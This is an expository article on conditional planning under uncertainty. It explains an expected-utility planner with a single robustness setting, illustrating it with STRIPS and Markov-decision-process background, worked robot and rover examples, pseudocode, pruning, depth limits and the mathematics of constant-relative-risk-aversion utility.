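# Robust conditional planning by maximising expected utility

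## What is a conditional plan, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out in advance what a machine should do. A planning program, or planner, takes a description of the present situation, the possible actions and what its user wants, and returns a plan. The simplest plan is a fixed list of steps. A conditional plan has branches, which give the next action for each outcome the machine may observe. Branches matter when actions can go wrong, as when a robot's grip slips, and people loosely call a plan robust if it still does tolerably well in such cases. Pimentel and Brem (1994), in *Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments*, described a planner that looks for the conditional plan with the highest expected utility and has a single numerical setting for caution. Other planners maximise the chance of reaching a goal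 or guard against the worst outcome, and their plans can also be called robust.

### From a list of steps to a tree

Much of this work starts from STRIPS, a problem solver for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970). STRIPS represents a state of the world as a set of facts, such as where the robot is and where a box is. An operator describes one kind of action. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before the action is possible, its add-list holds the facts that the action makes true, and its delete-list holds those that stop being true. To work out the next state, the planner removes the facts on the delete-list, adds those on the add-list, and leaves everything else unchanged. Leaving the other facts unchanged by default saved a great deal of work. An earlier system needed a separate axiom for everything an action didn't affect, and it might then have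 to prove after each move that a given box had stayed put.

Pimentel and Brem give the example of a robot hand picking up a block. The operator's preconditions are that the hand is empty and the block is on the table. Its add-list has one fact, that the hand is holding the block. Its delete-list has three: that the block is on the table, that nothing is on top of it, and that the hand is empty. To put block A on block B, the planner chains two operators, picking up A and then stacking it on B. Every action is assumed to succeed, so the planner can work out the final state before the robot moves, and the robot can carry out the actions without checking the results.

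Real hands can drop things, so Pimentel and Brem replace the STRIPS operator with a *decision operator*, which has several possible outcomes, each with its own probability, add-list and delete-list. In their version, picking up a block works with probability 0.72 and otherwise changes nothing. Stacking also works with probability 0.72, but when it fails, the block lands on the table.

If the pick-up fails, the hand is still empty, so the robot cannot stack and the rest of the two-step list is useless. Both steps work with probability 0.72 × 0.72, or about 0.52. If the robot is allowed three actions and one branch, it can retry a failed pick-up before stacking, which raises the chance of ending with A on B to about 0.66. A fixed list of "pick up, pick up, stack" would not achieve this, because the second pick-up is impossible exactly when the first one worked. The plan has to choose the second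 action based on the result of the first.

Branches can also be alternatives rather than retries. In an example from *An Overview of Planning Under Uncertainty* (Blythe, 1999), someone moving house gets a weather report and then chooses between a road over a mountain and a road around it. Getting the report is an action whose only use is to determine which branch to follow. Without observations of some kind, a conditional plan is no better than a fixed list of actions. In *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* (Poole, 1996), a robot can base its next action only on what it senses and remembers, and its sensors can be wrong. For example, its detector for a lost key sometimes reports a key where there is none. Pimentel and Brem's plans branch on the state that actually results from an action, which amounts to assuming that the robot always sees that state correctly.

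STRIPS makes a second assumption that causes trouble when actions can fail. Its goal is a set of facts, and a final state either satisfies all of them or does not. Blythe gives the example of moving kitchen china by car. Unpacked china survives the drive with probability 0.7 and packed china with probability 0.95, but there is only time to pack half of it. Blythe assigns a utility of 10 to moving all the china unbroken, 6 to moving half of it unbroken, −100 to any breakage and 0 to staying put. Driving with everything unpacked has an expected utility of −23. Packing half and taking only that half has one of 0.7, which is slightly better than staying put. A planner with an all-or-nothing goal could not represent this comparison.

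Pimentel and Brem likewise give every state s a value v(s), and they rescale it so that the worst possible state has 0 and the best has 1:

V(s) = (v(s) − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

This normalised value V measures how good it would be for the plan to end in a given state, unlike the numbers in many search programs, which estimate a state's distance from a goal.

### Expected utility and risk

With probabilities and values in hand, a planner still needs some rule for comparing a plan that probably ends well with one that certainly ends adequately. Expected utility theory supplies one. A utility function U turns the value of each outcome into a number, and the expected utility of a plan is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

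EU = p₁U(V₁) + p₂U(V₂) + … + pₙU(Vₙ)

The planner chooses the plan for which this sum is largest.

The shape of U determines the planner's attitude to risk. Suppose a planner must choose between a sure outcome of V = 0.5 and a coin toss between V = 0 and V = 1, which has the same average. If U is V, both options have an expected utility of 0.5, so the planner is indifferent between them and is called *risk-neutral*. If U is the square root of V, the sure outcome has a utility of 0.707, while the toss still has an expected utility of 0.5. This planner is *risk-averse* because it prefers the sure outcome to a gamble with the same average. If U is V squared, the sure outcome has a utility of only 0.25, so the planner prefers the toss and is *risk-seeking*. The square root produces risk aversion because its curve flattens as V rises (it is *concave*), so going from 0 to 0.5 adds more utility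 than going from 0.5 to 1.

Whether this captures everything people mean by caution is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends rationally, but counts risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that it covers all rational preferences. A more practical limit is that expected utility is an average over many imagined executions, while a robot may carry out its plan only once.

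Feldman and Sproull, in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II* (1977), proposed joining this theory to planning. Their example is a hungry monkey that must push a box under some bananas and climb on it. The box is wooden with probability 0.8; a cardboard one collapses. Eating is worth 200 and the effort costs 74 in all, so success nets 126, while a collapse leaves the monkey 69 down, and the plan averages 87. Adding a branch in which the monkey clears away the wreckage and tries another box raises the average to 96. Feldman and Sproull also remarked that passing a plan's total through a curved function would express aversion to risk. (They call the function convex, where present usage would have concave.)

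The idea then received little attention while planning researchers worked on fast algorithms for the classical case. Pimentel and Brem date its return to the late 1980s, when researchers began putting probabilities into planners, and work on explicit utility functions followed. Blythe describes a resurgence in the 1990s and credits better methods for probabilistic inference, faster computers, and the success of Markov models in fields such as speech recognition.

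### The Markov decision process

Those Markov models provide the standard mathematical setting for planning under uncertainty, the *Markov decision process* (MDP). Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds one from a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, the probabilities of the starting states, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The process is called "Markov" because, once the current state is known, the history before it makes no difference to what happens next.

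Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, use the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and mail. When it tries to move to the next room, it succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise stays where it is. If its wheels wore out with use, its chance of success would depend on how far it had already driven, and the Markov assumption would fail. A designer could fix this by including wear in the state. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, the assumption is about the model. A designer can usually satisfy it by describing states in more detail, which increases the number of states.

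The solution to an MDP is normally a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state, including states that the machine may never reach from its starting point. A conditional plan starts from one state and covers only what can follow from its own actions. An MDP also usually adds up rewards along the way, often giving less weight to later ones, whereas Pimentel and Brem judge a plan only by the state where it ends. Poole does the same and argues that this loses little, because a designer can record costs in the state itself. His robot's state includes the resources it has left, so a long detour affects the final utility.

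The kind of problem Pimentel and Brem pose is thus an MDP with a limited number of steps and a single reward at the end. As in any MDP, the probabilities are taken as given.

### Three things that "robust" can mean

For Pimentel and Brem, robustness is a plan's capacity for "graceful degradation", meaning how well it performs when one or more of its actions fail. This robustness to failed actions concerns failures whose probability is already in the model. The model includes a 28% chance that stacking fails, for example, but the planner cannot predict whether a particular attempt will fail.

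But the 28% may be wrong. Perhaps the blocks are greasier than the designer thought and the true figure is 50%, in which case the plan that looked best may be a poor one. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) uses the common terms for these two kinds of uncertainty: *aleatoric* uncertainty is chance in the outcomes, and *epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance of the correct model, which more information can in principle reduce. MDPs deal with aleatoric uncertainty. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Suilen, Badings and colleagues write that the need for exact probabilities is often prohibitive in practice, since in many applications people can only estimate them from data. Robust MDPs replace each exact probability function with a set of possible ones. "Robust" here means doing well when the probabilities are wrong, and a planner can be robust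 in this sense without being robust in the sense that Pimentel and Brem wanted, or the other way round.

An action might fail because its outcome is random or because the designer is wrong about whether it can work at all. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) separates these easily confused cases with a test in which the action is tried twice. Suppose a gripper lifts a block with probability 0.72, independently each time. Two tries then give a 92% chance of at least one success. Suppose instead that the designer is 72% sure that this gripper can lift this block at all. Now the tries all succeed or all fail, so the chance of success stays at 72% after a second try. A retry branch does not help in this case, but a planner given only the figure 0.72 and told to treat every try as independent would still include one. Making the planner more risk-averse does not correct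 the mistake, because a curved utility function changes how the planner weighs outcomes but does not change their stated probabilities.

A model may also omit some things altogether. Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang (2020), in *Domain Concretization from Examples*, call these "unknown unknowns", in contrast to known unknowns, which the robot is aware it cannot see. A conditional plan has no branch for an outcome that nobody listed. The obvious remedy is to add the missing item to the model, as Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do for household robots in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*. A robot asked to serve a heated chicken burger may not know where the burger is, or how much time the plus button on the microwave adds. Their system has a language model guess at these gaps, then adds the guesses to the planning model, marked as unverified. Ordinary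 planning can then deal with them, and the planner mixes actions that check the guesses with actions that serve the burger.

A model can include events outside the robot's control. The planner in *Planning with External Events* (1994), for example, represents them explicitly, with probabilities, and designs plans around them. Rain is an ordinary risk if the model gives it a 10% chance, but if no one thought to include it, neither branches nor a cautious utility function will help unless the plan happens to have some slack.

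### One rover, three planners

Even with correct probabilities and a complete model, one must still decide what a planner should optimise. Boutilier and colleagues note that one could ask whether the office robot's actions guarantee the goal, maximise some measure of the results, or reach the goal with sufficient probability while almost certainly avoiding disaster. These criteria can lead to different plans.

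An invented example makes the disagreement concrete. A rover on another planet can do one of three things with the power it has left:

- **Press on.** It drives to a far site whatever happens. With probability 0.6 it gets there, which is the best possible result (V = 1). Otherwise it ends up stuck, with V = 0.
- **Approach and turn back.** It heads for the far site but gives up if the slope slips under its wheels. The chances are even, and the result is V = 0.9 if the slope holds and V = 0.4 if it slips.
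- **Sample a near rock.** This gives V = 0.5 for certain.

The mission team has set a goal of V ≥ 0.9.

| Plan | Chance of V ≥ 0.9 | Mean V | Mean of √V | Worst V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press on | **0.6** | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Approach and turn back | 0.5 | **0.65** | **0.791** | 0.4 |
| Sample a near rock | 0 | 0.50 | 0.707 | **0.5** |

A *success-probability planner* maximises the chance of reaching the stated goal, or looks for a plan whose chance exceeds some threshold. It chooses to press on, because that gives a 0.6 chance of reaching the goal rather than 0.5. It doesn't penalise the plan for the risk of the rover getting stuck, because outcomes with V = 0 and V = 0.4 both miss the goal and so count as equally bad.

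An expected-utility planner chooses the plan of turning back if the slope slips, whether it averages V or the square root of V. Taking the square root makes the planner risk-averse, which moves pressing on from second place to last among the three plans.

A *worst-case planner* ranks plans by the worst outcome each allows, so it sends the rover to the near rock. Turning back could at worst leave the rover 0.1 below what it would get at the near rock and could equally well leave it 0.4 above, but the planner ignores the better outcome. Some worst-case planners are stricter and accept only plans that cannot fail. Such a planner would return no plan here, because no plan is guaranteed to reach 0.9.

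Only one of the three plans has a branch, and the expected-utility planner chose it. If turning back were impossible, the choice would depend on the shape of the utility function. A planner that averaged V would press on (0.6 against 0.5), while one that averaged the square root of V would stay with the near rock (0.707 against 0.600).

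## How does the algorithm find the plan of highest expected utility?

Pimentel and Brem's planner works backwards from the states where a plan could end. It gives each of those states a utility, uses the utilities to work out how good each possible last action is, then does the same for the action before, and so on back to the present state. The conditional plan is the set of actions it has picked, one for each situation the plan could lead to.

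### Two equations and a tree

The planner uses decision operators to predict the results of actions. Pimentel and Brem treat an action a in a state s as a lottery over the operator's possible outcomes. Their notation allows the probabilities to depend on the state, although in their examples the chance of slipping while stacking is the same in every state.

Boutilier and colleagues describe a more detailed kind of operator, which sorts the possible states into contexts and gives each context its own list of outcomes. In their example, a robot handing over coffee in the user's office has a 5% chance of spilling it. If the robot tries to hand over the coffee anywhere else, there is a 70% chance that a passer-by takes it. With decision operators, a designer could write these two cases as separate actions with different preconditions.

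For a final state, the expected utility is just U(V(s)), the utility of its normalised value. Pimentel and Brem use U = V^(1−R), where the robustness factor R is the planner's caution setting. R = 0 gives U = V, and R = 0.5 gives the square root. Two equations cover everything before the end:

EU(s) = U(V(s)) if s is final; otherwise the largest EU(a | s) among the actions a

EU(a | s) = P₁ × EU(s₁) + P₂ × EU(s₂) + … + Pₖ × EU(sₖ)

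Here s₁ to sₖ are the states that the action's k outcomes lead to, and P₁ to Pₖ are their probabilities. The two equations are mutually recursive, but each step of the recursion moves one action closer to the end of the plan, so the calculation finishes.

The planner can choose its action but not the outcome, so the first equation takes a maximum over actions and the second takes an average over outcomes. The possibilities form an AND/OR tree. Each state is an OR node, where one action is enough, and each action is an AND node, where the plan must provide for every outcome. After working out the value of the starting state, the planner keeps only the best action at each state. This gives the conditional plan, in which any single path is an ordinary STRIPS list of steps.

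An action whose preconditions do not hold gets an expected utility of 0. This excludes it because utilities run from 0 to 1, so no possible action can score lower. Poole drops preconditions and lets the robot attempt any action at any time, because the robot may not know whether the preconditions hold but may still be sure enough to try. Pimentel and Brem's robot always knows its state, so it never has to make that judgement.

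Here, choosing the best action at each state separately produces the best plan as a whole, for two reasons. First, the value of a plan depends only on where it ends and the probabilities depend only on the current state, so the best way to continue from a state is the same however the robot got there. Second, improving what follows one outcome can never lower the weighted average above it in the tree. This saves a great deal of computation. With four actions at each state, two outcomes for each action and six steps, there are more than 10³⁷ conditional plans, but the tree has only 8⁶ = 262,144 end points.

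In pseudocode, with small corrections to the printed version, the procedure is:

```
value_of_state(s, depth):
    if s is final or depth = depth_limit:
        return U(V(s))
    best := -1
    for each action a whose preconditions hold in s:
        eu := value_of_action(a, s, depth)
        if eu > best:
            best := eu
            choice := a
    add to the plan: in s at this depth, do choice
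    return best

value_of_action(a, s, depth):
    sum := 0
    for each outcome i of a:
        next := s - delete_list(a, i) + add_list(a, i)
        sum := sum + P(i | a, s) * value_of_state(next, depth + 1)
    return sum
```

The planner starts by calling value_of_state(present state, 0). It follows one branch all the way down before it tries the next, so it doesn't have to hold the whole tree in memory.

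Game programs use nearly the same calculation. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026), in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games*, trace it to Donald Michie's expectiminimax of 1966, which averages values over dice rolls and takes the maximum on the player's turns and the minimum on the opponent's. Pimentel and Brem's planner is expectiminimax without the opponent. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave combined expectiminimax's rule for passing values up the tree with a more selective search and got the best average results among the methods they compared on eight games, including backgammon.

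### A small tree worked by hand

In an invented example, a robot tries to stack a block and succeeds with probability 0.72. Success on the first try is the best possible result (V = 1). If the robot fails, it can leave the block where it fell, which gives V = 0.5 for certain, or retry. The retry also succeeds with probability 0.72, but the lost time lowers the value of success to 0.8, and a second drop breaks the block (V = 0).

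```
stack
 |-- succeeds (0.72): V = 1
 |-- fails (0.28), then choose:
       |-- retry
       |     |-- succeeds (0.72): V = 0.8
       |     |-- fails    (0.28): V = 0
       |-- settle: V = 0.5
```

The planner has to decide what to do after a failure before it can say what stacking is worth.

| | U = V (R = 0) | U = √V (R = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | 0.72 × 0.8 = **0.576** | 0.72 × 0.894 = 0.644 |
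| Settle | 0.5 | **0.707** |
| Stack | 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.576 = 0.881 | 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.707 = 0.918 |

The risk-neutral planner retries, while the cautious one settles. Retrying and settling have equal expected utility when 0.72 × 0.8^(1−R) = 0.5^(1−R). Dividing by 0.8^(1−R) gives 0.72 = 0.625^(1−R), so 1 − R = ln 0.72 / ln 0.625 ≈ 0.70. The choice therefore changes from retrying to settling as R rises past about 0.30.

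The figures 0.881 and 0.918 are on different utility scales, so they do not show that the cautious plan is better. When V itself is averaged, the plan that retries scores 0.881 and the cautious plan, which settles, scores 0.86. The cautious plan therefore averages about 0.02 less, but it removes a 7.8% chance (0.28 × 0.28) of breaking the block.

In this example, caution changes only what the robot does after a failure. Both plans stack first, and they would do so even if the robot could settle for 0.5 at the start. Stacking and then settling after a failure never ends below 0.5 and usually ends at 1, so it is better at every allowed value of R. With a better safe option, the first action would also depend on R. Suppose the robot could put the block on a shelf for a certain V = 0.87. The risk-neutral planner would still stack (expected utility 0.881 against 0.87), but the planner using √V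 would choose the shelf (0.933 against 0.918).

The algorithm must apply the utility function at the ends of the tree, before averaging. If it averaged V up the tree and took the square root afterwards, retrying would score √0.576 = 0.759 against 0.707 for settling, and the planner would retry. Taking the square root of the averages never changes which of them is largest, so such a planner would be risk-neutral whatever its setting.

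The tree also shows why the printed code needs correcting. After the loop over actions, Pimentel and Brem's procedure adds the best action to the plan but returns EU(a | s), where a is now the last action in the list. Their equations make clear that they meant to return the maximum. If U = V and settling is listed last, the code as printed would put the retry in the plan but return 0.5 for the failure state instead of 0.576. Stacking would then be worth 0.86, and the planner would wrongly prefer the shelf.

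### Dropping an action before finishing it

The planner can often reject an action without evaluating all of its outcomes. No utility exceeds 1, so an action's expected utility is at most the probability-weighted utility of the outcomes evaluated so far plus the total probability of the remaining outcomes. The planner can reject the action once this upper bound is no higher than the expected utility of the best alternative.

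Suppose the risk-neutral planner has evaluated the shelf option at 0.87 and then considers a third option, tossing the block into place. With probability 0.3 the block lands on the floor, where V = 0.2, which contributes 0.06. The other outcomes can add at most 0.7, so the toss is worth at most 0.76. This is less than 0.87, so the planner rejects the toss, however large the tree beneath those other outcomes.

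*Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains* (Dearden and Boutilier, 2013) uses the same test, called utility pruning, for a robot that delivers coffee and snacks. The test removed about 20% of the states from a search five actions deep. It works especially well when the planner looks at the most probable outcomes first, because that leaves little probability for the rest. Another test, based on the known error of the value estimates, took more time than it saved.

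Carrying a bound further down the tree is harder. In a game tree without dice, values pass up the tree unchanged, so a program can compare a position several moves ahead directly with the best alternative found near the top. A chance node averages the values below it, so the bound must be adjusted before the comparison. Ballard (1983), in *The \*-Minimax Search Procedure for Trees Containing Chance Nodes*, worked out how to do this for games such as backgammon.

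In the stacking problem, the planner already has the shelf at 0.87 when it starts on stacking. Success contributes 0.72. For stacking to beat the shelf, the failure branch must be worth some x for which

0.72 + 0.28x > 0.87, so x > 0.15 / 0.28 ≈ 0.536

The planner can drop settling (0.5) because it is below this value. Retrying (0.576) is above it and makes stacking the better plan. If the planner had compared both options with the original 0.87, it would have dropped both and chosen the shelf.

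In general, let α be the value to beat, S the sum so far, q the probability of the other outcomes still to come, and p the probability of the outcome that the planner is about to examine. That outcome has to be worth more than

α′ = (α − S − q) / p

A negative result means the outcome cannot rule the action out by itself. At the next state down, the planner uses the higher of α′ and the value of the best action it has found there, then rescales again at the next chance node. *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues, 2013) gives an equivalent formula for any range of values. Ballard's example has three equally likely outcomes, values between −10 and 10, and a bound of 4. The first outcome turns out to be worth 2. The third might be worth 10, so the second needs only to exceed 0, because (2 + 0 + 10) / 3 = 4.

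An unadjusted bound can also be too lenient. If an outcome with probability 0.1 turns out to be worth nothing, the remaining 0.9 must be worth more than 0.87 / 0.9 ≈ 0.967 to beat the shelf. A planner still using 0.87 would keep exploring a branch that could not lead to a better plan.

Pimentel and Brem's short account of pruning does not mention this adjustment. They define the bound as the highest current value among the states above an action, and prune as soon as the action's value cannot exceed it. That rule would make the mistake with the shelf if it were applied across a chance node. They write that pruning significantly improved efficiency but give no figures.

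Ballard's figures give a rough idea of what to expect, although much of his saving depends on having an opponent. In trees with 20 branches at every node and randomly ordered moves, his basic method still examined about 80% of the end points, while an improved version examined 42%. The improved version first examines one opponent reply for each outcome. The opponent will choose that reply or one that is worse for the player, so this gives an upper limit on the outcome's value. In Pimentel and Brem's problem, the planner makes the next choice, so examining one action gives only a lower limit, which cannot show that an action is too poor to keep.

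Another of Ballard's shortcuts is less useful here. If only one opening move remains and it is certain to beat the rest, a game program can play it without working out its exact value, but a conditional planner still has to fill in the branches that follow.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of game-playing methods, notes that Ballard's search did not become popular.

### What the depth limit costs

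The tree grows exponentially with the number of actions, so Pimentel and Brem stop it at a fixed depth and treat every state there as final. They acknowledge two drawbacks: the plan extends no further than the limit, and the expected utilities become approximate, so the chosen actions may not be the best. A limit of six actions does no harm if the task really ends after six. The limit becomes a problem when the robot could go on, because V is the value of stopping in a state and does not include what the robot could do from there.

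The shelf example shows how this can change a decision even when the blocks, the probabilities and the planner's attitude to risk stay the same. With a limit of two actions, the risk-neutral planner includes the possible retry, values stacking at 0.881 and stacks. With a limit of one, it treats a failed stack as the end, with V = 0.5. It then values stacking at 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86, so it chooses the shelf at 0.87.

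The limit can also leave the planner with an action it cannot use well. Moving a block takes two actions, a pick-up and a stack, so an odd limit may leave one action over. A pick-up at that point has only the value the designer assigned to holding a block. Pimentel and Brem's code has no option to stop early, so a robot that has finished a good tower must still use its last action, even if that means starting to take the tower apart. Dearden and Boutilier mention a remedy, which is to add an action that does nothing. Raising the limit can then never lower the computed value of a state, because the robot can always stop where it would have stopped before.

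The limit also hides later risks from a planner that is meant to be cautious. For example, a rover might reach a high ledge on its last planned action. If V gives the ledge a high value, the planner counts that value as a sure gain, even though the rover may still have to make a dangerous descent. Raising R would not help, because the curve of the utility function affects only gambles inside the tree.

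Dearden and Boutilier reduce these problems by giving each state at the limit an estimate of its future value as well as its immediate reward. They obtain the estimates by solving a simplified version of the problem, in which their delivery robot gets no credit for delivering snacks. They then count the states, out of 256, in which the robot's resulting behaviour was worth less than the best possible. There were 137 when the planner looked one or two actions ahead, 132 for three, 22 for four and 8 for five. The fourth step removed most of the errors, probably because fetching a snack takes four actions if all goes well (leave the office, buy it, return and hand it over), so a shorter search could not cover the whole errand.

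This suggests choosing a limit long enough to cover the longest errand that matters, but a designer may not know how long that is. Hassoon and Dredze (2026), in *Capability-Gated Planning*, prove that any fixed limit can fail for planners that choose experiments by how much information they can gain within it. In their construction, the planner can keep making cheap, weak measurements or can build an instrument that would answer the question at once. If building takes one step more than the planner can look ahead, the first step appears to spend money without gaining information, so the planner never takes it. A longer lookahead solves that problem, but for any fixed limit there is another problem with a longer building phase. Hassoon and Dredze designed these cases to be difficult and do not claim that they are common in real science. Pimentel and Brem's planner has the same weakness whenever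 preparation adds nothing to V until after the limit.

Looking further ahead usually helps, but not always. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes how researchers in the 1980s found artificial games in which a deeper search led to worse moves. Later researchers found that the effect was strongest when there are many moves to choose from, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the program's estimates take only a few distinct values. Researchers have also seen it in problems with a single decision-maker. Dearden and Boutilier did not see it in any problem they tested, but they warn that it could occur.

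The effect comes from treating a guess about the future as a fact, so it should not arise if V is the true value of stopping and the robot does stop when the plan ends. In that case, if the model is correct and the robot has an action that does nothing, a plan with a longer limit has an expected utility at least as high as one with a shorter limit.

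## How does one number make the plan more cautious?

The robustness factor R enters the calculation in only one place, the utility function that Pimentel and Brem apply at the ends of the tree:

U = V^(1−R), where 0 ≤ R < 1

At R = 0 the planner is risk-neutral. Any higher value gives a concave utility curve, such as the square root at R = 0.5, and the curve bends more sharply as R rises.

Economists measure this bend with the Arrow-Pratt coefficients of risk aversion. The absolute coefficient is −U''/U', where U' is the slope of the utility function and U'' is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by U' is necessary because doubling every utility doubles U'' without changing any choice. The relative coefficient is the absolute one multiplied by V. For Pimentel and Brem's function:

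U' = (1−R) V^(−R)

U'' = −R(1−R) V^(−R−1)

−V · U''/U' = R

So R is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and it is the same at every V. Economists call functions with this property the power family, or the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) family. Researchers use this family most often when they fit utility functions to data, according to Wakker (2008) in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*. Wakker's parameter is the exponent, 1 − R.

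"Relative" here means relative to V, which measures how far a state is above the worst one. The absolute coefficient is R/V, so the planner is more averse to a gamble of a given size when it is close to the worst state.

### One gamble at different settings

Take a gamble that ends at V = 0.9 or V = 0.1 with even chances. Its *certainty equivalent* is the sure value that the planner ranks equal to it. To find this, average the utilities and then undo the utility function:

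CE = (0.5 × 0.9^(1−R) + 0.5 × 0.1^(1−R))^(1/(1−R))

| R | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.452 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 |
| 0.75 | 0.348 |
| 0.9 | 0.319 |
| approaching 1 | approaching 0.300 |

For R = 0.5, squaring the average of the square roots of the two outcomes gives exactly (0.9 + 0.1 + 2√0.09)/4 = 1.6/4 = 0.4. The limit of 0.3 is the geometric mean of the two outcomes, √(0.9 × 0.1).

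The planner takes any sure value above the gamble's certainty equivalent and refuses any below it. When offered a sure 0.45, it narrowly prefers the gamble at R = 0.25 but takes the sure value at R = 0.5. The same kind of switch made the robot in the stacking example settle instead of retrying.

The planner gives up more to avoid a gamble between low values than one with the same spread between high values. At R = 0.5, a coin toss between 0.3 and 0.1 is worth 0.187, which is 0.013 below its average. A toss between 1 and 0.8 is worth only 0.003 less than its average.

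Pimentel and Brem's description of the setting as a trade-off between a higher expected value and a lower variance is roughly right, but two gambles with the same mean and variance can have different certainty equivalents. A gamble that gives V = 0.82 with probability 25/41 (about 0.61) and V = 0 otherwise has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, the same as the gamble between 0.9 and 0.1. At R = 0.5, though, its certainty equivalent is 0.305 instead of 0.4, because its bad outcome is the worst state.

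### What happens as R approaches 1

Even at the highest settings, Pimentel and Brem's planner is less cautious than a worst-case planner. Offered a sure 0.2 in place of the gamble between 0.9 and 0.1, a worst-case planner accepts, since 0.2 is better than 0.1. Their planner refuses at every setting they allow, because the gamble is always worth more than 0.3.

The more cautious functions in the power family have R greater than 1. At R = 1, the formula V^(1−R) would give every state above the worst a utility of 1, so it could not rank them. The natural replacement is the logarithm of V, whose curvature is the limit of the power functions' curvature as R approaches 1. Above R = 1 the exponent is negative, so the function needs a minus sign in front to give better states higher utilities. The planner switches from the gamble to the sure 0.2 at about R = 1.74, and at R = 2 it values the gamble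 at 0.18. The gamble's value approaches its worst outcome, 0.1, only as R grows without limit.

Pimentel and Brem stop short of R = 1, so they use only what Wakker calls the least-concave half of the family. Wakker illustrates what researchers lose by doing this with a person who values gambles between living 50 more years and living 10. The person rates an even chance of the longer life as equal to 19 years for certain, a 75% chance as equal to 29, and a 25% chance as equal to 13.5. Positive exponents never give predictions below 22.4, 33.4 and 14.95 years, so a researcher who uses only those might conclude that the power family doesn't suit this person. An exponent of −0.52, or R = 1.52, fits all three answers to within a tenth of a year.

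Pimentel and Brem do not explain their upper limit, but there is a good reason for it. At R = 1 and above, the utility of V = 0 is minus infinity. Any plan that might reach the worst state would then score minus infinity, whether the risk was one in a million or a certainty. Choices between amounts close to zero also become extreme. Wakker points out that at R = 2, a person would take $2 for certain over a coin toss between $1 and any other prize, however large.

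Even below 1, the worst state gets special treatment at high settings. As R approaches 1, V^(1−R) approaches 1 for every V above 0, but it stays at 0 when V = 0. A plan's expected utility therefore approaches the probability of ending anywhere above the worst state. More precisely, when R is close to 1,

EU ≈ P(V > 0) + (1−R) × (the sum of p × ln V over the outcomes with V > 0)

The first term decides between two plans unless they have the same chance of avoiding the worst state. The second term then favours the plan whose other outcomes have the higher geometric mean. The sure 0.2 and the gamble between 0.9 and 0.1 tie on the first term because neither ever reaches the worst state. The gamble wins on the second because its geometric mean is 0.3, which is more than 0.2.

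The planner may also face a choice between a sure 0.1 and a gamble with a 90% chance of the best state and a 10% chance of the worst. The gamble averages 0.9, and at R = 0.9 the planner still takes it. Above about R = 0.954, it switches to the sure 0.1, giving up 0.8 of average value to remove the 10% risk. Yet even at R = 0.96, it would choose the gamble between 0.9 and 0.1 over a sure 0.3. A very high R therefore produces a planner that gives up a lot of average value to avoid the worst state but is only moderately careful about other states. That may suit a designer whose worst state is a wrecked robot, but not one who also wants to avoid states that are merely bad.

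For such cases, Wakker mentions adding a small amount to every input so that none is zero. With V + 0.1 in place of V, a designer can use settings above 1 without infinite utilities. At R = 2.5, the gamble is then worth just under 0.2, and the planner accepts the sure 0.2. These utilities are negative, and Pimentel and Brem give impossible actions a score of 0, so an impossible action would look best unless the designer rescaled the utilities to run from 0 to 1. The designer would also have to choose the added amount, so the planner would no longer have a single setting.

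The range also excludes negative values of R, which would make the planner seek risk. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, describe a robot in a competition where only first place counts. If the robot is probably a little slower than its rivals, its designer should want it to take chances, and a negative R would make it do so. At R = −1 the utility is V squared, and the gamble between 0.9 and 0.1 is worth 0.64, more than its average of 0.5. Pimentel and Brem wanted robustness, so they did not need negative values.

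### Why the worst state matters

All these results depend on where the scale has its zero, and Pimentel and Brem's formula for V puts it at the worst state in the domain. Suppose a designer has been working with the gamble between 0.9 and 0.1 at R = 0.5, where it ties with a sure 0.4. The designer then adds a laboratory fire to the list of possible states. The fire is as far below the old worst state as the best state is above it, and neither option can cause it. The new scale is twice as long, so each V becomes (V + 1)/2:

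| | Old scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of the gamble | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.95 or 0.55 |
| Certainty equivalent at R = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.736 |
| Sure alternative | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Adding a disaster that cannot happen has made the planner bolder. It now prefers the gamble, although the options, their probabilities and R have not changed. Raising R as far as allowed does not restore the tie. As R approaches 1, the gamble's worth on the new scale falls only to 0.723, and reaching the 0.7 needed for a tie would require R ≈ 1.87.

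Economists know this effect well. Meyer and Meyer (2005), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, show that a person's coefficient depends on how a study defines the outcome. If Y = a + bX, the coefficient for X is the coefficient for Y multiplied by bX/(a + bX). Here X is the old V, Y is the new one, and a and b are both one half, so

R on the old scale = R on the new scale × V/(1 + V)

A setting of 0.5 on the new scale is equivalent to about 0.24 on the old one at V = 0.9, and to less than 0.05 at V = 0.1. The new planner is least cautious, by the old measure, in the states where the old planner was most cautious. If the designer kept adding worse states, V/(1 + V) would be replaced by ever smaller fractions, and the planner would become practically risk-neutral about everything else.

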